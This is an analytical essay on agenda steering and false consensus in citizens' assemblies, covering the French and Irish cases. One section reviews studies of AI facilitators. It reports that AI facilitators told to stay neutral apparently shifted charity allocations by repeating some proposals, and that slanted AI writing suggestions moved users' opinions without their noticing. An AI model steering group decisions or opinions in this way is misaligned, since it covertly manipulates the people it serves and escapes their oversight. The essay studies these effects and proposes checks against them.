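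In Ireland the secretariat drafted the ballot papers from the issues members had prioritised, sent members the drafts and revised them in response to comments. Members settled the final wording at the last meeting. On cannabis they could choose among keeping the existing law, a limited health diversion scheme for first-time offenders, a "comprehensive health-led" response, tolerance of possession without mandatory referral to health services, and legalisation with regulation.

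Under the health-led option, possession would remain illegal, but the State would treat it mainly as a health matter. The assembly left parliament to decide whether to end prison sentences and how often someone could avoid court. The Journal's *'There is no time to waste'* explains that the resulting recommendation could mean anything from a few referrals before prosecution to the end of prison sentences for drug use. An option this broad can attract people who would disagree about any precise version of it. Splitting it into a strict and a lenient version would have been just as reasonable, and parliament would have learned more from the result.

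### The ballot

At the French convention's final session, citizens voted on 150 measures grouped into 44 blocks of up to 13 measures. The organisers had told them the rules only a few hours earlier. Many objected to the short notice and wanted to vote on each measure separately, but the block vote went ahead. Citizens approved 43 blocks, nearly all by 85 per cent or more.

Anyone who liked most of a block but disliked one measure had to accept or reject the whole block, so a measure that most citizens opposed could still pass if the rest of its block was popular. Giraudet and colleagues think that this procedure raised approval rates. The only measure that citizens rejected, a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours, was in a block by itself, which fits their view. But many citizens thought this proposal unrealistic, and it might have failed in any block. Trust may also help explain the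 high approval rates. Each citizen had helped to draft only about a fifth of the measures, and on average citizens rated their confidence in the other groups' work at 7.8 out of 10. Without separate votes on the measures, nobody can tell how much the blocks affected approval.

A second French vote shows the limits of organisers' influence. Some members of the governance committee had said they personally supported a referendum, as had one of the guarantors who were supposed to oversee the fairness of the process. But most citizens voted against holding a referendum on the technical measures.

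The Irish vote on cannabis allows a more exact analysis, because the Citizens' Assembly published every stage of the count. Members ranked the options, and at each stage the tellers eliminated the least popular one and transferred its ballots to their next available preferences.

| Option | First count | Second count | Third count | Fourth count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legalisation and regulation | 36 | 36 | 38 | 38 |
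| Comprehensive health-led | 23 | 25 | 32 | 39 |
| Status quo | 10 | 13 | 13 | – |
| Tolerance | 9 | 9 | – | – |
| Health diversion | 8 | – | – | – |
| No further preference | – | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Legalisation led by 13 votes on first preferences but lost by one. According to The Journal, a woman told the chair that nobody had explained the process properly and that several people had ranked only one option. Reid and his colleagues replied that Ireland uses the same system in all its elections. Another member, Kerry Anne Lawless, wrote that more than 15 members were confused about the options. She said that she and others had asked for another vote, but that the organisers showed no interest in even putting the request to the members.

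Incomplete rankings probably did not stop legalisation from winning. The nine ballots that ran out of preferences had all been counted for the status quo or health diversion, the most restrictive options. Of the ballots that did move from those options to one of the two finalists, nine went to the health-led response and none to legalisation, so fuller rankings would probably have increased the health-led majority.

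Confusion about what the options meant is more serious, because the result would have been reversed if one health-led voter had switched to legalisation. But nobody recorded which options the confused members chose, and clearer explanations could have moved votes in either direction. The voting rule also affected the result. If the option with the most first preferences had won, the same ballots would have produced a recommendation to legalise cannabis, with 42 per cent support. That rule is defensible, but it suits five overlapping options poorly because it ignores what most voters thought of the leading option.

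The figures thus show that the result was fragile, but not that the organisers changed it. A repeat vote would have given the losing side a second chance, but the organisers could still have let members decide whether to hold one.

They also had some control over emphasis in the final report. On the last day, members asked for the recommendations to mention the confusion and to treat cannabis differently, according to posts by Crainn that Hot Press reproduced. Recommendation 17 calls for a health-led response to possession of drugs in general and does not single out cannabis. The chair's foreword and the executive summary both record how closely members divided on it, but a politician who reads only the list of recommendations will not learn of the split.

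### Safeguards and where they failed

Organisers usually try to prevent steering by sharing control of the agenda. The Irish assembly had a steering group of members, an advisory support group and a group of people with direct experience of drug use. The French assembly had a mixed governance committee and three guarantors, who reported on fairness after each session. A committee with varied members is likely to notice a slanted briefing, but may still agree to omit a topic that all its members find inconvenient. Guarantors lose some of their authority when one of them takes a side.

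Publication helps outsiders check the process. The Irish assembly streamed its public sessions and put the presentations and submissions online. Its published count lets readers separate the complaint about rankings from the complaint about confusion. But publishing information after a vote cannot help members who needed it beforehand. The French convention kept its group discussions and drafting confidential from the sixth session onwards to protect the citizens from outside pressure, but this made it harder for outsiders to check the final drafting.

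Deliberative polls rely heavily on balanced briefings. In New Haven, the moderators tried to ensure that groups considered every argument in the briefing materials. This protects an unpopular argument only if the briefing includes it. If it doesn't, the group may never discuss the argument, even with a conscientious moderator.

The most direct safeguard is members' power to change the agenda. Irish members reworded the ballot papers and could amend the explanations attached to them. French citizens abolished a special group on cross-cutting issues after complaining that it took active members away from their own groups. This power worked best when members had time to use it. It was much weaker when they wanted a speaker the committee had not invited, or learned the voting rules on the day of the vote. Organisers can easily fix both problems by publishing the rules a meeting in advance and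 letting members choose a few speakers.

### A test for agenda steering

Any choice about the agenda should be judged by whether participants could see it, whether they could change it, and whether a different reasonable choice would have altered the result. The same test applies whether a person or an AI system made the choice.

Participants can see a choice only if they know about it before it takes effect and have some idea of the alternatives. They can change it only if they have enough time and a procedure that leads to an answer, so a chance to complain is not enough. A reasonable alternative is one that an organiser with no stake in the outcome could defend. If alternatives did not have to be reasonable, almost every process would fail, because a sufficiently absurd ballot can change any result.

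A choice is agenda steering if participants could not see or realistically change it, and a reasonable alternative would have produced a different result. If nobody knows whether the result would have differed, steering is only suspected. By this standard, the French block vote is the most suspicious choice in either assembly. Citizens learned of it late and objected without success, and separate votes might well have defeated some measures. The omission of energy supply is harder to judge, since citizens could see the five themes and had changed other parts of the agenda. Members of the Irish assembly had helped to write the options on the cannabis ballot, which counts in the organisers' favour, but their request for another vote was apparently not considered.

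Organisers can collect the missing evidence without running a second assembly. They could give half the tables a different order of topics, as in New Haven, and compare the two halves' opinions before any binding vote. With a ballot like the French one, they could also have citizens vote separately on a few measures drawn at random from the blocks. If a measure passed in its block but failed by itself, grouping the measures would have changed the result.

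## Agenda steering by AI facilitators

In the French and Irish assemblies, the choices most likely to have steered members came at identifiable moments, such as the drafting of a ballot. An AI facilitator in a live discussion makes smaller choices in every message about which proposals to repeat and which to leave out. Participants can read each message, but its effect on the result may be detectable only by comparing many groups.

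### Dividing real money among charities

Researchers at Google DeepMind made such a comparison in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), which reports two studies with 879 online participants. They worked in groups of three to divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each round, group members privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split in a text chat for up to five minutes, and then privately split the budget again. The group's decision was the average of these final splits. Participants knew that groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went. Every group completed three rounds under three conditions, in random order.

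The first study, with 204 people, compared three language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), each given the same short instruction to help the group reach an exact split. The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation styles against having no facilitator. A summarising facilitator restated members' views and pointed out where they overlapped or conflicted. A "principles-based" facilitator watched for six problems, such as one member dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and responded with a suitable question. The researchers told both to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

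The facilitators made no significant difference to agreement. On a scale with a maximum of 100, agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points in discussions without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the principles-based one. There was little room for improvement, since at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with a perfect score.

An organiser who measured only agreement would have missed a difference in the allocations. The Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organisations, received a share 5.5 percentage points smaller in discussions with the principles-based facilitator than in discussions without a facilitator, and 3.8 points smaller with the summarising facilitator. For a charity that would otherwise have received a third of the budget, a loss of 5.5 points is about a sixth of its money.

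### How a summary can become an anchor

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggested anchoring as an explanation. The facilitators often repeated the splits that members had proposed, and repeating an unusual proposal can make it an anchor, a number that people start from and then adjust too little. A facilitator could move a decision this way without expressing an opinion.

Suppose two members of a group want to give a charity 40 per cent of the budget and the third wants to give it 10. The average is 30. If they talk among themselves and each moves a fifth of the way towards that average, they end at 38, 38 and 14, and the charity still gets 30 per cent. Now suppose a facilitator keeps mentioning the proposal of 10 per cent. The other two members each move a fifth of the way towards 10, while its proposer stays put. They end at 34, 34 and 10, and the charity gets 26 per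 cent. The gap between members narrows from 30 points to 24 in both cases, so a measure of agreement would not show the charity's loss of four points.

Something similar may have happened in one discussion from the first study, where participants went by animal names. Bear proposed giving two animal charities 40 per cent each and an orphans' charity 20. Alligator had chosen 50 per cent for each animal charity but offered to change. Gemini restated both splits, and nine seconds later Bear said that 50–50 would be fine too. Gemini then asked the others to confirm 50–50 and announced it as the group's decision. The group agreed, leaving the orphans' charity with nothing. In under 90 seconds, Gemini had sent five messages containing the 50–50 split and only one containing Bear's proposal. However, Gemini had also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a symbolic amount for the orphans, and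 Bear might have changed position anyway.

The facilitators had plenty of opportunity to emphasise particular points because they wrote much more than the members. In the first study, Gemini wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three members together wrote 116. In the discussions GPT-5 mini facilitated, it wrote about 580 words and the members wrote 100.

Anchoring does not fully explain the loss to the Global Fund for Women. Parisi and colleagues noticed restated proposals particularly with the summarising facilitator, but the charity's share fell more with the principles-based one. Repetition would lower one charity's share across many groups only if facilitators repeated low proposals more often than high ones, or if low proposals were more persuasive, and the researchers measured neither. They could test the anchoring explanation by having a facilitator repeat every proposal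 in some groups and mention only the highest and lowest figures in others.

### Feeling included

Participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator, and many wrote that it made sure everyone was heard. Those who preferred the summarising facilitator made 90 such comments, and those who preferred the principles-based one made 106. Participants who preferred no facilitator did not mention inclusion.

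But participation was no more equal in groups with a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality by the variance in the number of messages each member of a group sent. The variance was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising facilitator and 2.14 with the principles-based one. These differences are small given the margins of error. Groups with a facilitator also sent slightly fewer messages of their own, 14 per discussion instead of 15. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion". Acknowledgements and summaries can make a discussion feel fairer without giving quiet members a larger part in it.

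After each round, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they had felt heard. The average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind, so the impression of greater inclusion comes from the reasons people gave for their preferences, not from their ratings of the discussions. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants reported greater trust when facilitators steered, but the published questionnaire contains no question about trust. The answers show only what participants preferred. That preference is still a warning to organisers, because anyone who chose a facilitator by popularity would have picked one whose groups gave less to the Global Fund for Women.

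### How reliable the result is

The researchers designed the studies to measure agreement and examined the individual charities as an exploratory analysis. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, so about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The results for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001) would survive the standard correction for 18 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.003. But the test assumes independent observations, so if the researchers counted the three members of each group separately, the evidence is weaker than it looks, as it is in Spada and Vreeland's experiment with moderators at Yale. The researchers also compared final allocations, not changes from the initial ones, so part of the difference may have existed before anyone wrote anything.

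The setting differs from an assembly in important ways. Participants had a financial reason to agree, though the money went to charity, and this incentive may have made them more willing to accept whatever split the facilitator repeated. They had only five minutes, which left little time to reconsider. The models were small, fast ones from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The experiment also had no human facilitator for comparison. A person summarising the same chats might have repeated the same proposals, so the experiment cannot show that AI facilitators steer more than people do.

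Whether this counts as steering depends partly on what participants could see and change. They saw every message and gave their final answers in private, so they could resist any particular suggestion. But nobody in a group of three could know that discussions with a facilitator were producing smaller donations to one charity, because discovering that required data from many groups. Participants therefore had no chance to object to it. If the difference is real, it meets the definition of steering.

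### Questions, options and briefings

A facilitator that writes the options has more direct control than one that repeats them. In another discussion from the first study, GPT-5 mini opened with three lettered options for splitting money among a rainforest charity, a children's charity and humanitarian aid for Sudan. It labelled the option that gave Sudan half the money "urgent need", which was partly an argument for that split. One member answered only "option b", the letter of that option.

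Later in the same discussion, a member called Swan asked for 40–40–20 and added that the 20 was for the rainforest. When GPT-5 mini averaged the members' wishes, it swapped two of Swan's figures, entering 40 for the rainforest and 20 for Sudan. It proposed 21 per cent for the rainforest, 34 for the children and 45 for Sudan. With Swan's figures in the right order, the proposal would have been 14, 34 and 52. The message showed the arithmetic, but the chat closed four seconds later. Members could still enter their own figures privately, which is a good reason to keep a private vote after any AI-written proposal.

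The developers of the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which more than 30,000 people had used by the end of 2025, chose to avoid this kind of intervention. In deliberative polls, human moderators are not supposed to rephrase what people say or poll the group on its opinions. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) explains that the platform therefore has no summaries, no fact-checking and no moderator character. Generative AI can help draft an agenda with arguments for and against each proposal, but human experts vet it. During the discussion, AI software tracks which vetted arguments the group has discussed least, and the platform mentions one of them in some of its prompts encouraging people to speak.

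Participants can check the platform's choice of prompts fairly easily, though not completely, because they can open the full list of arguments and compare a prompt with it. They can also ignore the prompt. The platform can send prompts to individuals privately, so other members may not know why somebody has raised a point. If a group neglected an argument because everyone thought it was weak, a prompt gives that argument extra time. An argument that the experts left off the list never appears in a prompt. The platform skips some prompts at random so that its developers can measure how well prompts work. The same data could show whether prompts change opinions.

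Briefings are harder for participants to check because many of them are new to the subject. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of slant in AI-written answers, which would apply equally well to briefings. A text can present one position as the only defensible one, use loaded contrasts or hedge only one side's claims, omit one side's facts or arguments, or make moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. Attentive readers can notice loaded words, but they can't notice a missing argument unless they already know it, so people who hold the competing positions should check the draft before participants see it. The study used language models to judge the answers, but a model checking a briefing may overlook the same arguments as the model that wrote it.

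### Choosing which questions the experts answer

Participants usually submit far more questions than a panel of experts has time to answer. On the Stanford platform, each small group ranks its members' questions and normally submits two, and an administrator chooses the final list. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audited the lists for 12 expert panels, eight from a deliberation on American political reform and four from two international forums on AI chatbots and agents.

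Their audit uses a principle called justified representation. If *n* people submit questions and the panel answers *k* of them, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar concerns deserves a question. For example, if 56 people submit questions and the panel answers seven, any eight people with similar concerns deserve one. The auditors find the largest group whose members would all have been better served by the same unselected question, then divide its size by *n*/*k* to get a score. A score below 1 means no group large enough to deserve a question went without one.

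The moderators' lists failed this test on six of the 12 panels. The worst result was 2.23, on a panel that answered 11 of 293 questions. A group of about 27 people with similar concerns was large enough to deserve a question, but a group of about 60 would have been better served by a question the moderator left out. Random lists for the same panel averaged 1.27.

De and colleagues tried two automated methods on the same submissions. An optimisation program picked the most representative list of participants' own questions, and that list passed on every panel. GPT-4o wrote new questions that summarised the submissions, and the researchers ran it 100 times per panel. Its best list always passed, but organisers who ran it once could expect only its average score, which was worse than 1 on three panels and worse than the moderator's on two. De and colleagues' conclusion that AI-written lists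 consistently outperform human selection holds for the best of 100 attempts but not for a typical one.

The audit is also limited because nobody asked the participants whether the chosen questions met their concerns. The researchers inferred this from how similar the questions were, using a language model's numerical representation of each text. Two questions can be similar by this measure and still favor different positions. One participant asked how people could trust proportional representation and learn about it. GPT-4o's best list for that panel includes a question on voter education but none on whether people can trust proportional representation. Its first question, "What are the most cost-effective ways to implement Ranked Choice Voting?", presupposes that the country should adopt it, though a later question is about the cost of new voting machines.

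A list of participants' own questions is much easier to check than a list written by AI. Everyone can see whether their question is on it, and organisers can publish the submissions and the selection rule so that others can repeat the calculation. If AI writes the questions, participants need to see the new wording beside the originals and have time to change it. Gelauff and colleagues count it as an advantage that the platform can produce a list within minutes and send participants straight to the panel, but this leaves participants no time to object. An organiser with 100 AI-written lists can also choose among several that pass the audit, and may prefer the one with the most comfortable questions. Organisers can prevent this by announcing beforehand that the panel will receive the list with the lowest score, which is the most representative one.

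### Political slant in suggested wording

AI systems can also influence a discussion through the wording they suggest to participants, for example when a platform offers to improve a written statement. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several popular families systematically pushed texts on contested topics in particular directions when drafting or improving them. The paper's mathematical model and simulations suggest that such biases can grow as people respond to one another's AI-edited texts.

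Suggested wording can change what people think as well as what they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, including the death penalty and standardised tests in education, with an AI assistant that suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people notice this shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments, perhaps because people had written the slanted sentences themselves. But the researchers slanted the assistant on purpose, so an ordinary one may have less effect.

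Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Warnings may work better in conversation, since a chatbot's argument is easier to discount than a sentence one has partly written. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested messages about bias that people read before talking to ChatGPT, and found that a model persuades less when people think it is biased. But such warnings could lead people to dismiss sound points. In the experiments that Enríquez and colleagues cite, people recognised bias only in a chatbot that disagreed with them, so the assembly members whose side benefits from a slant are the least likely to report it.

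Suggested wording appears to meet the test for steering. Participants can see and reject each suggestion, but they can't see that the suggestions lean one way, and the experiments indicate that opinions would have been different without them. Organisers can look for this effect by withholding suggestions from a random part of the group. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how conversations with a model change people's views with how four American deliberative polls changed views on the same proposals. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, but a close match would be weaker evidence of impartiality, because the polls' own briefings influenced their results.

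### What participants can check for themselves

*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) argues that opaque AI systems should not choose which arguments people see before a binding vote, however well they perform. A participant who suspects that such a system is hiding their side's arguments cannot reproduce the ranking or tell deliberate suppression from an accident of training. The paper compares this to an accurate vote count that nobody can audit. It proposes a published rule that uses only the number of endorsements and the links participants make when one argument rebuts or reinforces another, without interpreting the arguments themselves. Each voter can adjust the weights.

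In about 17,000 simulated runs, the arguments the rule selected covered nearly as many of the available reasons as the best possible selection, falling short by 3.5 percentage points. But when every simulated author gave proper reasons, a random selection covered about as many. The rule did better than random selection at showing a wide range of reasons early in the list and at handling submissions that gave no reasons. However, a published rule can still be vulnerable to manipulation. When a coordinated group flooded the simulation with arguments that all made the same point, coverage fell from 81 to 34 per cent, or to 44 per cent with a countermeasure.

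Human chairs would fail this standard too, since nobody can recompute a chair's choice of one speaker over another. Participants can at least ask the chair for a reason and judge the answer. An AI facilitator can also give a reason when asked, but that reason may not describe how it actually made the choice. The case for a rule whose results anyone can recompute is therefore strongest where the task is simple enough for one, such as choosing among participants' own questions or displaying arguments from a published list.

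Summaries and rewritten questions involve interpretation, so no simple rule can replace them. Participants can check them if they see the originals and have time to make corrections. They cannot detect omissions from a briefing on an unfamiliar subject, anchoring that recurs across groups, or a consistent slant in suggested wording. Outside experts can look for the omissions, but detecting the anchoring or slant requires comparing many groups with and without the AI system. Parisi and colleagues used 225 groups of three in their second study, while an assembly of 99 people would make only 33. Most assemblies are too small to detect a shift of five points during their own meetings, so somebody would have to test the system on many practice groups beforehand.

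## False consensus and how assemblies have produced or prevented it

Agenda steering changes what a group decides, while false consensus overstates how far its members agree on reflection and in private. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. A chair can mistake silence for assent, and a drafter can find wording loose enough to cover a quarrel. (Psychologists use the term "false consensus effect" for something else, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinions.)

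### What counts as agreement

In 2000 a citizens' jury of 12 people spent four days on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north-east of Australia. The jurors ranked five options, from sealing the road with bitumen to closing it. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, report that no option was the first choice of more than four jurors beforehand, and that seven wanted the road closed afterwards. It would be accurate to report that most jurors favoured closure, but reporting that the jury agreed on it would be false consensus unless the other five had also come to support it.

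Agreement is genuine when participants would privately endorse the same recommendation on its merits, even if their reasons differ. Some people wanted to keep the track because they put the local community's needs first, and others because they thought tourism would make more people care about the forest. Their agreement was real, but evidence that the track was damaging the forest could have ended it.

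In a compromise, people accept an option because they prefer it to what would otherwise happen. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of environmentalists who accept "responsible development" in mediation because they fear the irresponsible kind. Anyone reporting the outcome can record their acceptance but should not claim that they wanted the development.

People can also consent to a fair process while disagreeing with its result. A juror outvoted seven to five might think the jury should recommend closure because the majority chose it, and still believe closure is a mistake.

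Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) argue in *The Ends of Deliberation* that good deliberation should produce meta-consensus, which is agreement about the nature of an issue but not necessarily about what to do. They distinguish three kinds. In normative meta-consensus, people accept one another's values as legitimate but rank them differently. In epistemic meta-consensus, they accept the other side's factual beliefs as credible. In preference meta-consensus, they agree on which options are acceptable or on how to order the options along a scale, such as from most to least road access. The rise in single-peaked rankings at the New Haven deliberative poll is evidence of preference meta-consensus.

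A dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado shows how a group can report meta-consensus honestly. Its 60 to 70 participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. After months of meetings, they agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit the range of moral perspectives in a community. They recommended moral education in schools, which the activists still disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians still disliked. They acknowledged their moral disagreement in the text, so it didn't exaggerate what they shared. Reporting that the two sides had come to respect each other would have overstated their agreement, because the fundamentalists still thought the state should deny gay people legal protection.

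### Vague wording, fatigue and near-unanimity

Suppose every member of an assembly signs the sentence "Farming must become sustainable while protecting rural livelihoods". Each would affirm it in private, so the consensus on that sentence is real. But if the report presents it as the assembly's answer on whether to reduce the number of cattle, and half the members oppose any reduction, readers will infer an agreement that does not exist. The agreement a report claims therefore has to include any agreement a reasonable reader would infer from it. The vague sentence does no harm if it is followed by an account of how members divided over cattle.

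A dissenter who signs because she is tired is harder to classify. Suppose she has objected all afternoon and signs at six o'clock so that everyone can go home. If she says a week later that the text is wrong, her signature overstated the agreement. If she says she can live with it, she compromised, and if she says the others were right, she was persuaded. The signature is the same in all three cases, so the definition refers to what people hold on reflection, and somebody has to ask her again when she is rested to find that out.

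A near-unanimous vote is genuine consensus when it results from real persuasion, as when support for a proposal rises from 55 to 95 per cent because an expert corrects a mistake about its cost. Fuerstein (2014), in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*, points out that unanimity among scientists tends to arouse suspicion because complicated questions rarely produce it. This is a reason to check a near-unanimous vote, but not to discount it.

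Niemeyer and Dryzek suggest checking for false consensus with a test they call inter-subjective rationality. After good deliberation, people who agree on what to do should tend to agree on the relevant reasons, and people who disagree on one should disagree on the other. If 95 per cent of members support a proposal but their views of its costs and benefits differ as widely as before, something other than argument may have moved them. The test is not conclusive, since people can sincerely support the same policy for different reasons, as some did with the Bloomfield Track.

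### Whether deliberation should aim at consensus

The case for consensus begins with freedom, because if everyone bound by a decision agrees with it, nobody has to obey a rule they reject. Joshua Cohen therefore held that an outcome is legitimate only if free and equal people could reach reasoned agreement on it, and Jürgen Habermas set a similar test for laws. But Habermas concedes that people agree more easily about means than about values, as Grönlund, Setälä and Herne (2008) note in *Deliberation and Civic Virtue*.

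However, both theories concern what people *could* agree on under ideal conditions. An assembly that has run out of time on a Sunday afternoon doesn't meet those conditions, so its unanimity lacks the authority that the theories give to ideal agreement. An organiser who presses for unanimity to gain that authority may destroy the freedom that authority depends on.

Pluralists object to the ideal of consensus itself. Iris Marion Young argued that groups seeking the common good too easily equate it with the interests of their more powerful members, and expect everyone else to set aside their particular concerns. Chantal Mouffe regards conflict as a permanent part of politics, and thinks that pursuing a universal rational consensus threatens democracy by hiding that conflict. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention the radical groups of the 1970s that decided everything by consensus, where critics found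 that a ban on dissent concealed informal oppression. If the pluralists are right, pressure to agree mostly removes the objections of people who already have little power.

Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that pluralists need some agreement too. Mouffe rejects differences that involve subordination, and Young wants people to turn private desires into appeals to justice, so both need a shared standard for which claims deserve respect. Dryzek and Niemeyer propose seeking meta-consensus while letting people keep disagreeing about the decision. This requires less of participants, but every meta-consensus excludes some values and beliefs, and whoever decides what to exclude can leave out an inconvenient one. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept this, and say that both the content of a meta-consensus and how the group reached it need critical scrutiny.

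Fuerstein thinks that deliberators should not aim at consensus, even meta-consensus. He compares consensus to falling asleep, which people achieve only by focusing on something else. Agreement is sometimes valuable whatever its content, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. But if agreement were the only purpose of a debate, any position people could agree on would be as good as any other, and they would have nothing to argue about. Scientists who adjusted their claims to present a united front would give the public less reason to believe them. By the same reasoning, an assembly's agreement is informative to a parliament only if members reached it by judging the proposals.

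Fuerstein limits his argument to questions that have a right or best answer independent of what people believe or want, though he thinks a very large share of political questions are of this kind. Where interests conflict, a group may need to look for terms that everyone can accept, and a facilitator can reasonably help. Mediation sometimes finds a solution that is better than splitting the difference. The danger is that facilitators, many of whom favour consensus, will be tempted to measure their own success by how few objections remain.

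### Whether discussion makes people conform

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when like-minded people deliberate, they end up with more extreme opinions than they started with, because they hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour and want to fit in with the group. A group that mildly supports a policy may therefore end up supporting it strongly and unanimously. Its members may sincerely express the same support in private, but they can hardly hold that opinion "on reflection" if they never heard the case against it.

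The evidence on whether deliberation polarises people is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers in which about half found that deliberation increased polarisation and half that it reduced it. *Internal dynamics at work* (Lindell, 2023) cites experiments, including Finnish ones, as evidence that rules of discussion, trained moderators and balanced information can weaken the tendency to polarise. Yet in one Finnish study of discussions about immigration, opinions did polarise against immigrants. The researchers identified the small number of immigrants in the groups as an important reason, and a moderator can't fully make up for missing participants.

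In the largest test, *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn combined 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They treated each group's discussion of each issue as one observation, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. They scored opinions before and after discussion on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three changes that critics of deliberation expect. In homogenisation, a group's opinions become more alike, so their standard deviation falls. In polarisation, the group's average moves towards the end of the scale it was already nearer. In domination, the average moves towards the initial opinion of the group's socially advantaged members, defined by gender, education, income or all three.

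| Change | Share of group-issue pairs | Average size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

A negative figure means that groups moved the opposite way on average. The homogenisation was slight: if two people in a group of twenty each moved a tenth of the scale closer to the average, the standard deviation would fall by about 0.015. The spread of opinion changed little even though the average participant moved about a fifth of the scale on each issue.

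Luskin and colleagues infer that participants were mainly weighing the arguments, because social pressure would have produced all three changes regularly. That inference depends on their assumption that honest deliberation brings people together about as often as it moves them apart. The results better support the narrower claim that discussion does not have to make people conform.

Results from deliberative polls are much weaker evidence about citizens' assemblies, because the polls avoid joint decisions, discourage shows of hands during the discussion and assign people to groups at random. Luskin and colleagues expect members' views to become more alike when a group is trying to reach consensus, and acknowledge that this effect is sometimes strong in other formats. Their study measures only private opinions, so it cannot show whether a public report would have overstated the agreement.

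When opinions converge, everyone may have moved towards the middle without changing their order, or some people may have changed sides. Averages and standard deviations cannot distinguish the two. Goyal and colleagues compared them in online deliberative polls that Meta sponsored in 2022 and 2023, with 6,342 and 1,529 participants and a control group each time. They used Kendall's τ, which equals 1 if the more favourable person in every pair of participants remains the more favourable, and falls as more pairs swap places. It was lower among deliberators than in the control group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023.

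The difference is consistent but small. On a typical question in 2022, τ was 0.248 for deliberators and 0.296 for the control group, so about 62 per cent of pairs kept their order with deliberation and 65 per cent without it. Reordering also does not rule out conformity. If each small group converged on its own average, and those averages differed, people would change order across the whole sample even though everyone had followed their group.

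In the control groups, where people answered the same questions twice without deliberating, disagreement fell on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 43 of 44 in 2023, typically by about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Among deliberators, it rose on 28 questions in 2022 and on four in 2023. Repeating the questionnaire may therefore explain some of the slight homogenisation in the 21 earlier polls. The same doubt applies to any claim, made without a control group, that discussion or AI mediation brought people together.

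Goyal and colleagues also analysed transcripts from a 2021 event with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. Groups moved further towards a proposal when more of their members' statements supported it, and even people who said nothing on that topic moved. Persuasion or conformity could explain this. The link was stronger when speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes, which suggests that reasons mattered. But the briefing could have changed people's minds before anyone spoke.

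### A common statement or a secret ballot

A Finnish experiment compared the two usual ways of ending a discussion. In November 2006, 135 people from the Turku region met for a day to consider whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. They read a briefing, questioned two supporters and two opponents of nuclear power, and talked for three hours in 12 moderated groups. Six groups then decided by secret ballot, and six wrote a common statement.

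*Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, 2010) reports no systematic difference between groups that wrote statements and groups that voted by ballot in how opinions changed or in signs of social pressure. Participants who began in their group's majority were no more likely than others to say they could present their views satisfactorily. But the statement groups improved more than the ballot groups on four questions about energy that the briefing did not answer, so they had presumably learned from the experts or one another.

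The experiment shows that people can write a text together without obvious pressure when the text has room for their disagreement. It does not show that joint statements are safe in general, because the researchers designed the writing procedure to avoid extreme group pressure. They asked groups to look for meta-consensus, meaning viewpoints and facts that everyone accepted, and did not require them to agree on the power plant. A group that has to produce one recommendation by the end of the day is under more pressure. With only six groups for each method, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

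### Danish consensus conferences

Denmark built joint agreement into its consensus conferences. A panel of lay people questions experts about a disputed technology and then writes a consensus report on how society should regulate or use it. The Danish Board of Technology, founded in 1986, became internationally known for these conferences, and one American institute listed 18 countries that had held them.

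Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, use the phrase "false consensusness", a pun on the Marxist term "false consciousness", for consensus-seeking that is inauthentic or overtly ideological. Their study is historical and conceptual, and explains why organisers and governments expect agreement. They do not compare the Danish reports with what panel members thought in private, or decide whether the reports were examples of false consensusness.

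Horst and Irwin argue that the Danish expectation of consensus grew out of a national ideal, rooted in the nineteenth century, of ordinary people seeking the common good through open debate. Elsewhere, governments have often hoped that dialogue would calm opposition to new technology. An organiser with that hope has a motive to report more agreement than exists. Horst and Irwin also describe "closure", when nobody openly challenges a policy any longer. Opponents may have stopped because they were persuaded or because their arguments no longer have any effect, and describing both groups as part of a consensus would misrepresent the second.

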